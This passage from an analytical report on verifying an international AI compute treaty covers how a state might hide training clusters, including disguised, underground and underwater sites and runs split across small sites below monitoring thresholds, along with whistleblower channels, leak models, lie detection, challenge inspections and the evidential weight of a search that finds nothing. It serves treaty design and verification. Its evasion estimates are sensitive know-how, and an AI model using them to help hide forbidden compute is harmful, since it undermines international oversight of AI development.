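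The amount of computing a state could hide also grows over time, because satellites detect cooling and power, and newer chips do more computing with the same power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the site at 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts in September 2026 and projects 904,000 H100e on 395 megawatts for the third quarter of 2028. If satellites can find only sites above 10 megawatts, a site just under that size could hold about 8,400 H100e at the 2026 ratio of computing to power and 22,900 at the projected 2028 ratio. A state would need new chips to gain this advantage, so the advantage is greatest for chips diverted shortly before an agreement starts, and tracking later production would limit it.

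### Disguised, underground and underwater sites

The simplest way to hide a data center is inside an ordinary industrial building, where trucks can deliver equipment and staff can come and go without attracting attention. Outsiders would have to notice its heat, electricity use or cooling equipment, all of which could also come from a working factory. Syria's disguised reactor is a discouraging precedent, because exposing it took photographs from inside.

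An underground site hides the cooling plant better, but its builders have to dig, and satellites can see the excavation and piles of rock. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) point out in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that a government might pass the work off as mining or civil engineering. Once the site is running, it still has to release its heat somewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten note that seismic sensors could pick up vibration from underground compressors and fans. The sensors have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but not search a whole country. Vibration damping might also defeat them.

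Teague and colleagues studied a more exotic option, a cluster of 100,000 H100e on the seabed. Underwater data centers already exist on a small scale. Microsoft kept a capsule with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than 1% of the servers failed. A Chinese company, Highlander, runs commercial capsules off Hainan. Cold seawater does most of the cooling, and cables carry power and data from the shore.

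A cluster of 100,000 H100e would need 150 to 200 megawatts and perhaps 75 to 100 capsules, spread over 2 to 9 hectares of seabed. Existing submarine cables can carry that much power, and cooling would be easier than on land. The main obstacle is repair. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster six times as large would be interrupted about every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging a connector or cleaning an optical fiber, and nobody can do that inside a sealed capsule without raising it. Teague and colleagues think a rich state could work around the problem with a great deal of spare equipment, but that this would take a lot of money and time.

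If the cluster did run, it would be hard to detect. Satellites cannot photograph anything 30 meters or so underwater, where the existing commercial capsules sit. Waste heat would slightly warm the water above, but in most open coastal water the warming would be smaller than the sea's natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. In calm water it might reach 0.7 to 2.4°C, so thermal satellites would be useful mainly for shallow bays and lakes.

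Sound can be detected from further away than heat, because transformers hum at a steady 100 or 120 hertz. Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating sensor could pick up the hum from about 5 to 20 kilometers away. That would usually put the sensor inside the other state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast. Offshore wind farms, pumping stations and ships produce the same tone, so hearing it would not identify the source. A small underwater drone could identify it by scanning the seabed with sonar, but the other state would probably notice the drone, so the agreement would have to permit such surveys.

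Building an underwater cluster is much easier to spot than running one. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes skills similar to those needed for the cluster's capsules, and the shipyards are large and well known. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can find ships that have switched their transponders off. Repairs would repeatedly bring vessels back to the same place. But a state that laid its cables before the agreement, or as part of an ordinary commercial project, would leave nothing unusual to see.

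Teague and colleagues conclude that a state wanting to cheat would more likely choose a disguised or underground site on land. That seems right, because such sites are cheaper and let technicians reach the machines. Land sites may be easier to detect once they are running, but a government can hide their construction far more easily.

### Training spread over many small sites

A state could divide the work among sites too small to notice instead of hiding a large one. In State B's earlier option of six sites with 1,700 H100e each, every site would draw about 2.4 megawatts, less than the largest site that Clymer's classifier missed.

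Ordinary training depends on very fast links between the chips. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their copies, and the sites compress what they send. In one early experiment, each copy took up to 500 steps between exchanges, with only a small loss of quality.

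The copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the work, and the waste grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 sites suggests a sixfold loss. State B would therefore lose little by using six sites. Even with the full eight-site penalty, its 10,200 chips could match the 10^25 FLOP run in about seven weeks instead of five. Scher and Thiergart judged that a government determined to break an agreement could easily accept a penalty of around 30%.

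Nobody has yet trained a frontier model over the internet. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) identifies Covenant-72B as the largest published run of this kind, at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the strictest proposed cap. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest such runs were 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs. Although they were growing about 20-fold a year, Epoch doubted that they would catch up this decade, mainly because volunteer projects would struggle to gather enough chips. A government with a hidden stock of chips does not have that problem, so the forecast is less reassuring about states than about volunteers.

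*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the technical options, warns that if the methods keep improving, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. It also cites the skeptic Mueller, who regards AI computing as ordinary distributed computing that no government could realistically control.

Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a simulator to test how large a training run could be split across small sites to avoid monitoring under the institute's own draft treaty, which covers groups of more than 16 H100s. He assumed that every site stayed below that limit and had only household internet speeds, and that the operator was willing to train for about two years. He estimated that the hardware would cost under $2 million for a run above 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for one above 10^25 and $3.8 billion for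 one above 10^26.

A training run spread across tiny sites can pass a compute threshold and still produce a weaker model than that much compute would normally yield. Tiny sites cannot hold large models, so the operator has to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient. Rahman calculates that the $3.8 billion run would produce a model only as good as one from an efficient run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP at one site, which a single hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e could complete in about ten weeks. Tiny sites therefore make sense mainly for breaking a very low cap, and a government with larger ambitions would do better with a few medium-sized sites.

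Rahman's estimates are uncertain at the top end. He fitted the simulator to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, extended the results to as many as 250 times that number, and assumed that the operator had plenty of fresh training data. However, Covenant-72B worked better than several of his original assumptions implied. The low thresholds look breakable either way, and the uncertainty matters most above 10^26 FLOP.

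The draft treaty already forbids this kind of training, since it treats any chips that work together over a network as one cluster. The rule is hard to enforce because an operator caught with one small group of chips could deny that it was part of a larger cluster. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore proposes a second limit, which would require owners to register any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s.

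A memory limit is needed because some chips have far more memory than an H100 for the same computing speed, so a site could stay under the speed limit and still hold a much larger model. In its April proposal, MIRI estimated that the memory limit would nearly double the cost of evasion and require five times as many sites. Rahman's fuller paper, published a month later, also estimated five times as many sites, but put the added cost at about 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The limit would affect few innocent owners, because a standard server with eight H100s has half the permitted memory.

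MIRI would combine the limit with chip tracking, rewards for whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits that can include undeclared sites. The United States and China could choose sites at random or on suspicion, and evidence at one site might lead inspectors to others. Rahman says inspectors should visit all the suspected sites at once, because newer training methods can continue after some sites are lost. Monitoring internet traffic would help very little, since encryption hides the content and the training can run on a connection slower than the average American home's.

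MIRI concluded in an April post that an evader was highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret, partly because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites. The runs in Rahman's May paper need a few thousand sites at most. Rahman rates chip tracking, the memory limit and challenge inspections as only moderately effective against a state. He rates whistleblower programs highly against private groups but poorly against states, because one government's program cannot easily reach people working on another government's secret project.

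## Could insiders or inspectors expose a hidden project?

State A would find it hard to run a whistleblower program inside State B, but some people in State B must know about the factory, including the drivers who delivered the chips, the electricians who wired the building, and the technicians who replace faulty parts. Scher thinks whistleblowers and traditional intelligence work would probably be the most effective ways to detect covert AI projects.

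He lists eight measures against such projects, in rough order of priority. The first is whistleblower channels. Intelligence agencies would then watch the organisations and researchers most capable of the work, by intercepting messages and checking bank records for chip rentals and hiring. They would also search for groups they did not yet know about. The remaining measures are interviews with researchers and officials, international search warrants, public orders from leaders to comply, lie detection and sting operations.

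The two most unusual items on the list, stings and leaders' orders to report improper activity, would do little against a government. In a sting, an undercover officer might offer a researcher a job in a secret laboratory, which would make real recruiters harder to trust. But B's police would not run stings against B's own project, and A's officers would be committing espionage if they ran one in B. Scher's precedent for leaders' orders is from 1973, when CIA director James Schlesinger told all employees to report any activity outside the agency's charter. Such an order could expose a project that an agency had started without its government's knowledge, but not one that the head of government had approved.

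### Giving insiders a safe way to talk

A whistleblower in State B needs a reason to take the risk. Scher suggests rewards modeled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty violation may produce no penalties to share, so the other parties would have to fund the rewards themselves, but they could afford large ones. At about $30,000 each, B's 10,000 chips cost around $300 million, so even a $30 million reward would be a tenth of what B spent on them. Scher also suggests offering asylum to a whistleblower's family, whom the government could otherwise punish.

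Getting a message out safely is hard. Baker and colleagues point out that ordinary encryption does not protect people whose government has them under video surveillance or has tampered with their computers. They propose that inspectors physically control a building near each AI developer's offices. The agreement would require the developer to send relevant employees there regularly, and every visit could last the same amount of time, so that neither a visit nor its length would mark anyone as an informer.

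During a visit, employees could check what the developer had declared about their own work, on a computer whose screen neither side's representative could see. Anyone who had spent months on a project missing from the declarations would notice. A government might send impostors, but each one would be another person who could reveal the deception. Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards only for reports that inspectors can confirm independently, to discourage false reports.

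The visits would work for organisations that inspectors already know about. State B would not put the factory's staff on the schedule, so the visits could expose the factory only indirectly, for example if B moved engineers there from a declared laboratory and their former colleagues mentioned it to inspectors.

Many other people would know something about a hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues list builders, maintenance workers, guards, suppliers and procurement clerks, among others. Inspectors could not meet them all in person, since the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each employ around 100,000 people. But B could not watch them all closely, and Baker and colleagues think anonymous internet tools might be good enough for people not under close surveillance to report what they know.

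An electrician who saw racks of AI chips in a factory might not realise that B had failed to declare them. The parties could let people check one address at a time against the list of declared sites, with a limit on the number of searches. That would help potential whistleblowers while keeping the full list secret, as armed forces would want.

### How quickly secrets leak

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model of how long a group can keep a secret. Grimes, a physicist, wanted to show that a hoax on the scale of a faked Moon landing would have come out long ago. The model counts only leaks from inside the group, deliberate or accidental, and assumes that one leak is enough to expose the secret. If p is the chance that any one person leaks in a year, and N people know the secret, then the chance that at least one of them leaks in a year is

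φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the chance of exposure within t years is

1 − e^(−φt).

For small groups, φ is almost exactly N × p, so doubling the number of people raises the risk as much as doubling the time.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders exposed, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. Edward Snowden revealed the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program after about six years, when the agency had about 30,000 staff. This gives p = 4.09 × 10^−6, or about four leaks a year for every million people. The Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated, gives nearly the same rate. The third case, faulty forensic work at the FBI, gives 2.45 × 10^−4, about 60 times as high.

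Grimes used the lowest rate, to be generous to the conspirators. For 30,000 people, φ is 0.115, and the chance of exposure over 15 years is 1 − e^(−1.73), or 82%. The table also covers smaller groups and the highest rate.

| People who know | Years | Chance of exposure at the lowest rate | Chance of exposure at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 15 | 82% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 2% | 66% |
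| 300 | 2 | 0.2% | 13% |
| 50 | 2 | 0.04% | 2% |

The project in the top row is about as large and as old as Biopreparat was when Vladimir Pasechnik defected, but one case cannot show whether a probability is right.

The percentages are very uncertain because p comes from only three cases. Grimes deliberately used high headcounts, which makes p too low. He counted every employee of the National Security Agency, for example, and if only 3,000 of them knew about PRISM, p would be ten times as high. But he could only use secrets that had come out, which makes p too high.

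All three secrets were also American. Snowden could fly to Hong Kong and give documents to newspapers that were free to print them. State B might confiscate passports and imprison leakers' relatives, so its p could be lower than any of Grimes's estimates. One leak may also not be enough to expose a project. Reports of the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk reached the West within months, but American experts argued about its cause for more than a decade.

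The difference between the rows is more reliable than any single figure. Whatever the true rate, a project with a few hundred people is much less likely to leak than one the size of Biopreparat.

### When few people need to know

Recent frontier models have taken hundreds of people to develop. Baker and colleagues counted 287 credited contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These counts leave out the people who build and maintain the data centers, but probably include many people a secret project wouldn't need.

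Once AI systems do the research, even fewer people could expose a hidden laboratory, perhaps only 50. Baker and colleagues expect that it would still involve some people, such as leaders, maintenance staff and those who oversee the AI systems.

Automation would do more to hide a project that started after AI could do the research than one that was already running. Grimes (2016) explains in *Correction* that his original formula holds only while the number of people stays constant. If it changes, an analyst has to calculate φ for each year and add up the results. At the highest rate, a project that cut its staff from 1,000 to 100 after the first year would appear to have a 27% chance of exposure over five years instead of 66%. But the 900 people who left would still know the secret. Some might be angry about losing their jobs, and B would have to keep watching all of them.

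The agreement's rules also affect how many people can expose a project. If the agreement forbade only certain kinds of training, a technician replacing faulty chips would have nothing definite to report, because he would not know what the chips were computing. If it required B to declare every large cluster, he could report an undeclared one just by giving its address.

Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring developers to train AIs that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. B could remove that training from its own copies, or never include it, but the people who did so would know about the violation. The requirement would not add much protection if B needed only two or three trusted people to get around it.

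### Searching records with AI

AI could also help State A search for hidden projects. An analyst would need about eight working years to read a million procurement notices at one minute each, while a language model could do it in days. Software could then compare the notices with company registers, job advertisements and electricity connections, and flag, for example, a furniture factory that had bought a large transformer and industrial chillers. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects scientific papers and other open sources to look for undeclared nuclear work, and Scher thinks an AI agreement could easily adopt the practice.

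A secret project can sometimes be detected because its researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the United States must be working on a bomb. An AI system could check thousands of researchers for similar gaps in publication. State A would learn little from this method today, because leading AI companies already keep much of their work secret. It would be more useful under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, where researchers would have to publish and anyone who stopped would stand out.

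Inspectors might also detect a hidden project if it used declared data centers. If B's secret laboratory had few chips, B would be tempted to test its ideas there and then run the final training on a large, monitored cluster. Scher proposes that inspectors use automated tools to review the code of training runs on declared chips for unpublished methods. An unexplained new method would suggest that someone had done the research elsewhere. This check would not help if B also did the final training in the factory.

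*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, is less optimistic. It argues that AI will make technical intelligence collection cheap but also spread so much disinformation and noise that human sources will become more important. State B could, for instance, generate thousands of fake purchase orders to hide the real ones. The article also says that security services may use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will meet their sources, which would make insiders like Pasechnik harder to recruit. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether AI searches of records can find a deliberately hidden site, so it is unclear whether AI helps those hiding a project more than those looking for it.

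### Lie detection

The Plan A scenario relies partly on lie detectors that are reliable for both people and AI systems, which do not yet exist. A member of the team wrote in an online reply that by 2040 the parties would be very confident that no covert project existed, because of advances such as lie detectors and ways to check AI workloads without exposing secrets. They added that a project of the assumed size would very likely be discovered even without these tools, though this would be less certain.

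There is little good evidence that current lie detection methods work. The CIA and the National Security Agency require all their staff to take polygraph tests, which record signs such as breathing, sweating and blood pressure. But Scher, citing a 2003 review by the US National Research Council, notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. People judging without instruments are right about 54% of the time in experiments where guessing would give 50%.

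In 2008 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the Pentagon, considered whether sensors or involuntary behaviour could reveal a person's hostile intentions. The panel thought a technological solution was far off and that cultural differences might be an insurmountable obstacle without years of training (reported in Aftergood 2021). The study is eighteen years old and dealt with covert combatants, so it is weak evidence about what AI could learn from a long interview in the 2030s.

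AI might find signs of lying that polygraph examiners miss, but developers would need many recordings of known lies to train it. They can easily record students lying about small things in a laboratory, but a detector that works on students may not work on trained officials protecting a state secret, who are harder to record.

Accuracy matters most when inspectors screen many people. Suppose they interview 2,000 of State B's researchers and officials, and 20 of them know about the factory. A detector that catches 80% of liars and wrongly flags 10% of honest people would flag 214 people, 16 of them liars and 198 of them honest. If there were no factory, it would still flag about 200, and chance alone could easily account for the difference. If the detector wrongly flagged only 1% of honest people, it would flag about 36 people with the factory and 20 without it, a difference that would be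 hard to explain by chance.

The same mediocre detector would be more useful for testing a few top officials. Suppose State A thinks there is a one-in-five chance that State B has a hidden project, and B's defence minister, who would certainly know, denies it and passes the test. If liars pass 20% of the time and honest people pass 90% of the time, the chance of a hidden project falls to about 5%. But the minister could train to beat the test, or B could keep the minister ignorant so that the denial is sincere. Soviet officials routinely deceived their own leaders about the germ program.

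Scher wants governments to sponsor research on lie detection, while Baker and colleagues decline to recommend it because it could be abused. Abuse could also make lie detection less effective at exposing a hidden project, because State B could use a reliable lie detector to vet the factory's staff before hiring them and to hunt for whistleblowers afterwards.

### The right to inspect any site

A tip from an insider is more useful if State A can send someone to check it. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, lets any member request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspection. Its Executive Council of 41 states can block an inspection only if three-quarters of them vote to do so within 12 hours of the request. The accused state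 has no right to refuse the inspection.

Even a "short-notice" inspection can give the host five days' warning. The OPCW has to notify the host at least 12 hours before the inspectors land in the country. The host can then dispute the boundaries of the site, and has up to 108 hours after the landing to let them in. Within 12 hours of the landing, it has to start recording the vehicles that leave the site, which still gives a convoy about a day after the notice to leave unrecorded. The host keeps these records itself until the inspectors reach the site.

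No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, partly because states have found gentler methods. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that the OPCW has successfully handled a range of cases in which members fell short of their obligations, through measures including informal clarification and technical help. These methods work well for reporting mistakes but less well when a government is hiding weapons.

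Serious accusations have not led to challenge inspections either. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention without requesting one, and Cuba's accusation about the American base at Guantanamo Bay did not lead to one. Requesting an inspection is risky. The accuser has to name a site, which may show the host what its spies know. If the inspectors find nothing, the host can claim to have been cleared, even if it moved the evidence before they arrived. The host may also demand an inspection in return.

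Syria was the clearest opportunity for a challenge inspection. On 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law article, argues that the three countries should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one target. An inspection might have settled what was in the buildings, though Syria would have had several days to empty them. The OPCW investigated chemical attacks in Syria through special missions rather than challenge inspections.

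Some analysts worry that the right to request inspections will stop deterring anyone because nobody uses it. The lack of requests could also mean that the threat of inspection works, and there is not enough evidence in the record to tell.

An AI agreement could make inspections routine, so that requesting one would not amount to an accusation. The Stockholm agreement of 1986 required European states, the United States and Canada to announce large military exercises and each to accept up to three short-notice inspections a year. The United States used this right within a year, sending officers to a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987. A yearly quota of AI inspections, some at random sites, would let State A visit the factory without revealing whether it had a tip.

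### Section 307

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but Section 307 of the 1998 US law that implements it lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. The law also forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. No president has had to decide whether to refuse a challenge inspection, because no member has requested one.

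Section 307 does not change American obligations to other members, so a president who used it would be breaking the treaty while acting lawfully at home. But other governments could reasonably expect a refusal at any sensitive site, which makes them less likely to request an inspection. They could also cite the law to justify their own refusals.

A country's implementing law can therefore introduce a national security exemption that negotiators kept out of the treaty. Each state would need to read the others' implementing laws as carefully as the treaty itself. The parties could agree that the treaty would not come into force until each legislature had passed a law without such an exemption. That would make ratification harder, particularly in the US Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes.

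### What inspectors could see

During a challenge inspection, a procedure called managed access lets the host hide secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking for banned substances. It may also limit how many buildings the inspectors can enter, though they choose which ones. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance in some other way.

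These rules would need changes to work for AI. A chemical weapons inspector can do the job with every computer in the building covered, but in State B's factory the computers are the evidence. An AI agreement would have to let the host hide screens, files and labels but still let inspectors open the servers. Inspectors could do this without learning secrets about the host's work, because a chip looks the same whatever it is computing.

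Inspectors would not have to open many servers. Suppose State B admits that a hall on an air base contains 5,000 servers but claims they are ordinary weather-forecasting machines, when 1,250 of them hold eight AI chips each. If the inspectors open 10 servers at random, the chance that they miss all the AI machines is 0.75^10, or about 6%. If they open 20, it is about 0.3%. They could also check the chips' serial numbers against a register of declared chips, which would help show where State B got them.

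Finding 10,000 undeclared chips would be enough to prove a violation, unless a national security exemption covered the base.

If B had moved the chips, the inspectors would find an empty hall with power and cooling for about 14 megawatts. That would be suspicious, but B could say it was preparing the hall for another use. Finding out what had happened there would require documents and witnesses. Scher's international warrants would let inspectors search files and computers as well as buildings, on the reasoning that researchers tend to record their ideas and experiments. A judge accepted by the host country could approve each warrant, to guard against both weak enforcement and foreign overreach.

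Armed forces would resist such searches far more strongly than they would resist a chip count. Scher and colleagues list the risk that verification could leak sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own draft treaty. At a military site, the files that would show whether B had trained a forbidden model might also contain its war plans, which managed access allows B to withhold.

Interviews at the site have a similar problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff, but only with the host's representatives in the room. Scher also suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee interviews, to prevent misconduct by the interviewers. This would protect the researcher from foreign pressure, but a technician sitting beside a government official is unlikely to reveal that trucks left the site the night before the inspection. The private visits that Baker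 and colleagues propose would give him a much better chance to talk.

### What a refusal would show

State B could refuse to let the inspectors in, as North Korea did in 1993. Baker and colleagues suggest treating such a refusal as a breach and letting the parties presume that it hides a more serious one. Even then, State A would have to judge whether the factory contains chips.

How strongly a refusal suggests guilt depends on how often innocent states refuse. Suppose State A thinks there is a 20% chance that a military site contains a hidden cluster, and that a guilty state would refuse an inspection 80% of the time. If an innocent state would refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal raises the chance to 67%. If every military had a clause like Section 307 and innocent states refused 60% of the time, a refusal would raise it only to 25%. A right of refusal would thus protect a guilty state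 both by keeping inspectors out and by making its refusal look normal.

Managed access gives an innocent state with real secrets an alternative to refusing outright. The state could cover everything in a server hall except the servers the inspectors picked, or keep the building closed and hand over its electricity meter readings, which would at least show whether it had used enough power to run a large cluster. A government that refused the inspection and every substitute would be much harder to believe.

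## How confident can states be when a search finds nothing?

A state that lets inspectors in may remain under suspicion even if they find nothing. UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed it, and returned in November 2002 with the right to go anywhere without notice. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that his staff had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. Nine days later US Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and the US-led invasion began on 20 March.

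ElBaradei was right. The Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people that searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had both ended its nuclear program and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

### Why the inspections in Iraq did not settle the matter

Governments had some reason to distrust a search that found nothing, because Iraq had hidden a large enrichment program from regular inspections before 1991. Its records also had gaps. Iraq said it had destroyed about 8,500 litres of anthrax in 1991, but Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, told the Security Council that Iraq had offered no convincing evidence. Nobody could easily tell whether the anthrax had been destroyed or hidden. State A would have the same trouble if State B claimed to have scrapped 10,000 chips years ago without recording their serial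 numbers.

Iraq had tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA took for centrifuge parts. Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely for artillery rockets, and the IAEA came to the same view. A country of Iraq's size buys many things that could be used in a weapons program, so some of its purchases will look suspicious whether or not it has one. Some of State B's orders for transformers and chillers would be ambiguous in the same way.

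In assessing Iraq's weapons, US intelligence analysts' worst mistake was to treat missing evidence as a sign of good concealment. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that they had in effect demanded proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. Saddam Hussein also had a reason to leave some doubt. He told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that, while he was keeping inspectors out, he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react.

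### What a clean search is worth

How much a clean search should reassure State A depends on how likely the search was to find a project if one existed. Let s be A's suspicion before the search and m the chance that the search would miss a real project. If it finds nothing, and an innocent state would always pass, then

suspicion afterwards = s × m ÷ (s × m + 1 − s).

Suppose a state thinks there is a 20% chance that another state has a hidden project. It searches with three methods, such as chip accounting, satellites and informants, each of which would catch half of all hidden projects, and finds nothing. If the methods fail independently, a project escapes all three with a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5%, and the state's suspicion falls to (0.2 × 0.125) ÷ (0.2 × 0.125 + 0.8), about 3%. If the methods tend to miss the same projects and together catch only 60%, a project escapes with a probability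 of 40%, and the suspicion falls only to (0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8), about 9%.

| Suspicion before the search | After, if the methods are independent | After, if they together catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 9% |
| 50% | 11% | 29% |
| 90% | 53% | 78% |

These catch rates are invented, because nobody has measured how often any of the methods would find a project that a government was hiding. The bottom row roughly represents a government that was already almost sure Iraq had a weapons program. Even after a good search found nothing, it would still have thought a program was more likely than not.

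If analysts believe that a guilty state would pass every inspection, no number of inspections that find nothing can change their minds. The theory that Beijing's new military complex hides an AI program has the same flaw. State A could avoid this mistake by writing down, before a search, what it would expect to find if State B were cheating.

### Six layers and their shared blind spots

The combined catch rate matters more than the number of methods. Baker and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal for raising it, with six "largely independent" layers of verification. Three depend on hardware: security features inside AI chips that could record what a chip computes, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters that help inspectors check whether declared work accounts for all the computing at a site. The other three depend on people: whistleblower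 programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements.

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, fully built, could verify compliance on its own. If each of the six layers independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it 1.6% of the time, and a search that found nothing would lower A's estimate of the chance of a violation from 20% to 0.4%.

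Of the six layers, probably only the three that depend on people could find State B's factory. The hardware layers mostly cover chips that inspectors already know about, and B took its chips before anyone fitted them with monitoring devices. Those layers still make it harder for B to cheat at declared sites. If the three layers that depend on people are independent, a search that finds nothing leaves a suspicion of about 3%.

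The methods for detecting a covert project are probably not independent of one another. Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblower programs depend on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal they are, and that interviews depend on how well those accomplices can lie. A state that picks 50 trusted staff and watches them closely weakens both methods at once, and leaves foreign intelligence agencies fewer people to recruit.

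Using several search methods helps much less if some projects are very well hidden. Suppose that no method can find four in ten hidden projects, and that each method catches five in six of the rest. Each method then catches half of all projects, as before, but three together catch just under 60%. Ten more methods of the same kind could not raise the total above 60%. A different kind of method that could find the well-hidden projects would help much more.

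Chip accounting looks like the best candidate, because it uses records from foreign factories that B cannot change by choosing loyal staff. But like the other methods, it can miss small projects. A small project leaves a small gap in the chip count, draws too little power to stand out from above, and employs few people. Koopmanschap and Barten expect combining independent methods to improve detection, but they also find that the signs of a hidden site weaken together as it shrinks. A clean result therefore gives State A much stronger evidence against a cluster of 500,000 chips than against one of 5,000.

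Some layers of verification are closer to ready than others. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, found plausible answers to every practical problem they identified. But many of the hardware tools do not exist yet, and a state could probably get around the hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews need relatively little preparation, so states would rely mostly on them in the first years of an agreement, even though their effectiveness is the least certain.

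### Warning time

A hidden project that escapes one search may not escape the next. If State A has a 30% chance of discovering State B's project in any given year, the chance that the project stays hidden is 70% for one year, about 50% for two years (0.7²), and about 3% for ten years (0.7¹⁰).

Discovering a covert project is useful only if it leaves states time to act. Warning time is the time between the discovery and the moment the project would reach the feared capability.

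| Time the project needs | Chance that it finishes undetected | Chance that A discovers it at least a year before the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 70% | 0% |
| 2 years | 49% | 30% |
| 5 years | 17% | 76% |
| 10 years | 3% | 96% |

The same intelligence effort is nearly useless against a one-year project but very effective against a ten-year one. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, writes that discovering a forbidden run after its developer has trained and copied the model gives "information, not a warning". Daley therefore wants checks that work during training and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

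The level of the cap also affects warning time. State B's 10,000 chips could pass a cap of 10^25 FLOP in 33 days, but if the dangerous capability takes a run of 10^27 FLOP, the same chips would need about nine years to reach it. State A would have most of those nine years to find a site that was already in violation. Better algorithms would shorten that time.

At declared sites, the delay between checks matters most. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argued against relying on government auditors who visit every month or so, since a company could do something dangerous as soon as they left. He prefers that research data centers publish their activity logs continuously. His worry is reasonable, because a declared site with 20,000 H100e could pass 10^25 FLOP in 17 days.

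A 30% annual chance of discovery may be optimistic. The ten nuclear activities that outsiders eventually exposed in Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran stayed hidden for about 98 years in total, which implies roughly a 10% chance of discovery per year. At that rate, a project stays hidden for two years 81% of the time and for ten years 35% of the time. The true nuclear rate might be lower still, because the count leaves out any program that remains secret. But inspectors hardly looked for undeclared sites before 1991, and states could pay for a proper search from the first day of an AI agreement.

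The calculations also assume that every project is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that half of all projects face a 50% chance of discovery each year and the other half face 10%. The average chance in the first year is still 30%, but 17% of projects stay hidden for ten years, six times as many as before. Searches soon find most of the easy ones, so nearly all the projects still hidden are ones that later searches will probably miss too.

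Even if State A's searches found nothing for many years, A's suspicion would not fall to zero, because B could start a new project at any time. If A thinks there is a 2% chance each year that B starts one, and a 30% chance of catching it in each year that it runs, A's estimate of the chance that B has a covert project eventually settles at around 5%.

### When cheating pays

State B will also be estimating its chances. Let p be the chance that A catches the project in time to stop it, G the gain to B if the project succeeds, and L the loss if A catches it. Cheating is worth (1 − p) × G − p × L on average, which is positive when

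p < G ÷ (G + L).

If success and punishment matter equally to B, A has to catch more than half of all projects to make cheating a bad bet. If punishment is four times as important, 20% is enough. A large prize changes the requirement enormously:

| Gain compared with the loss | Chance of being caught needed to deter B |
|---|---|
| A quarter as large | 20% |
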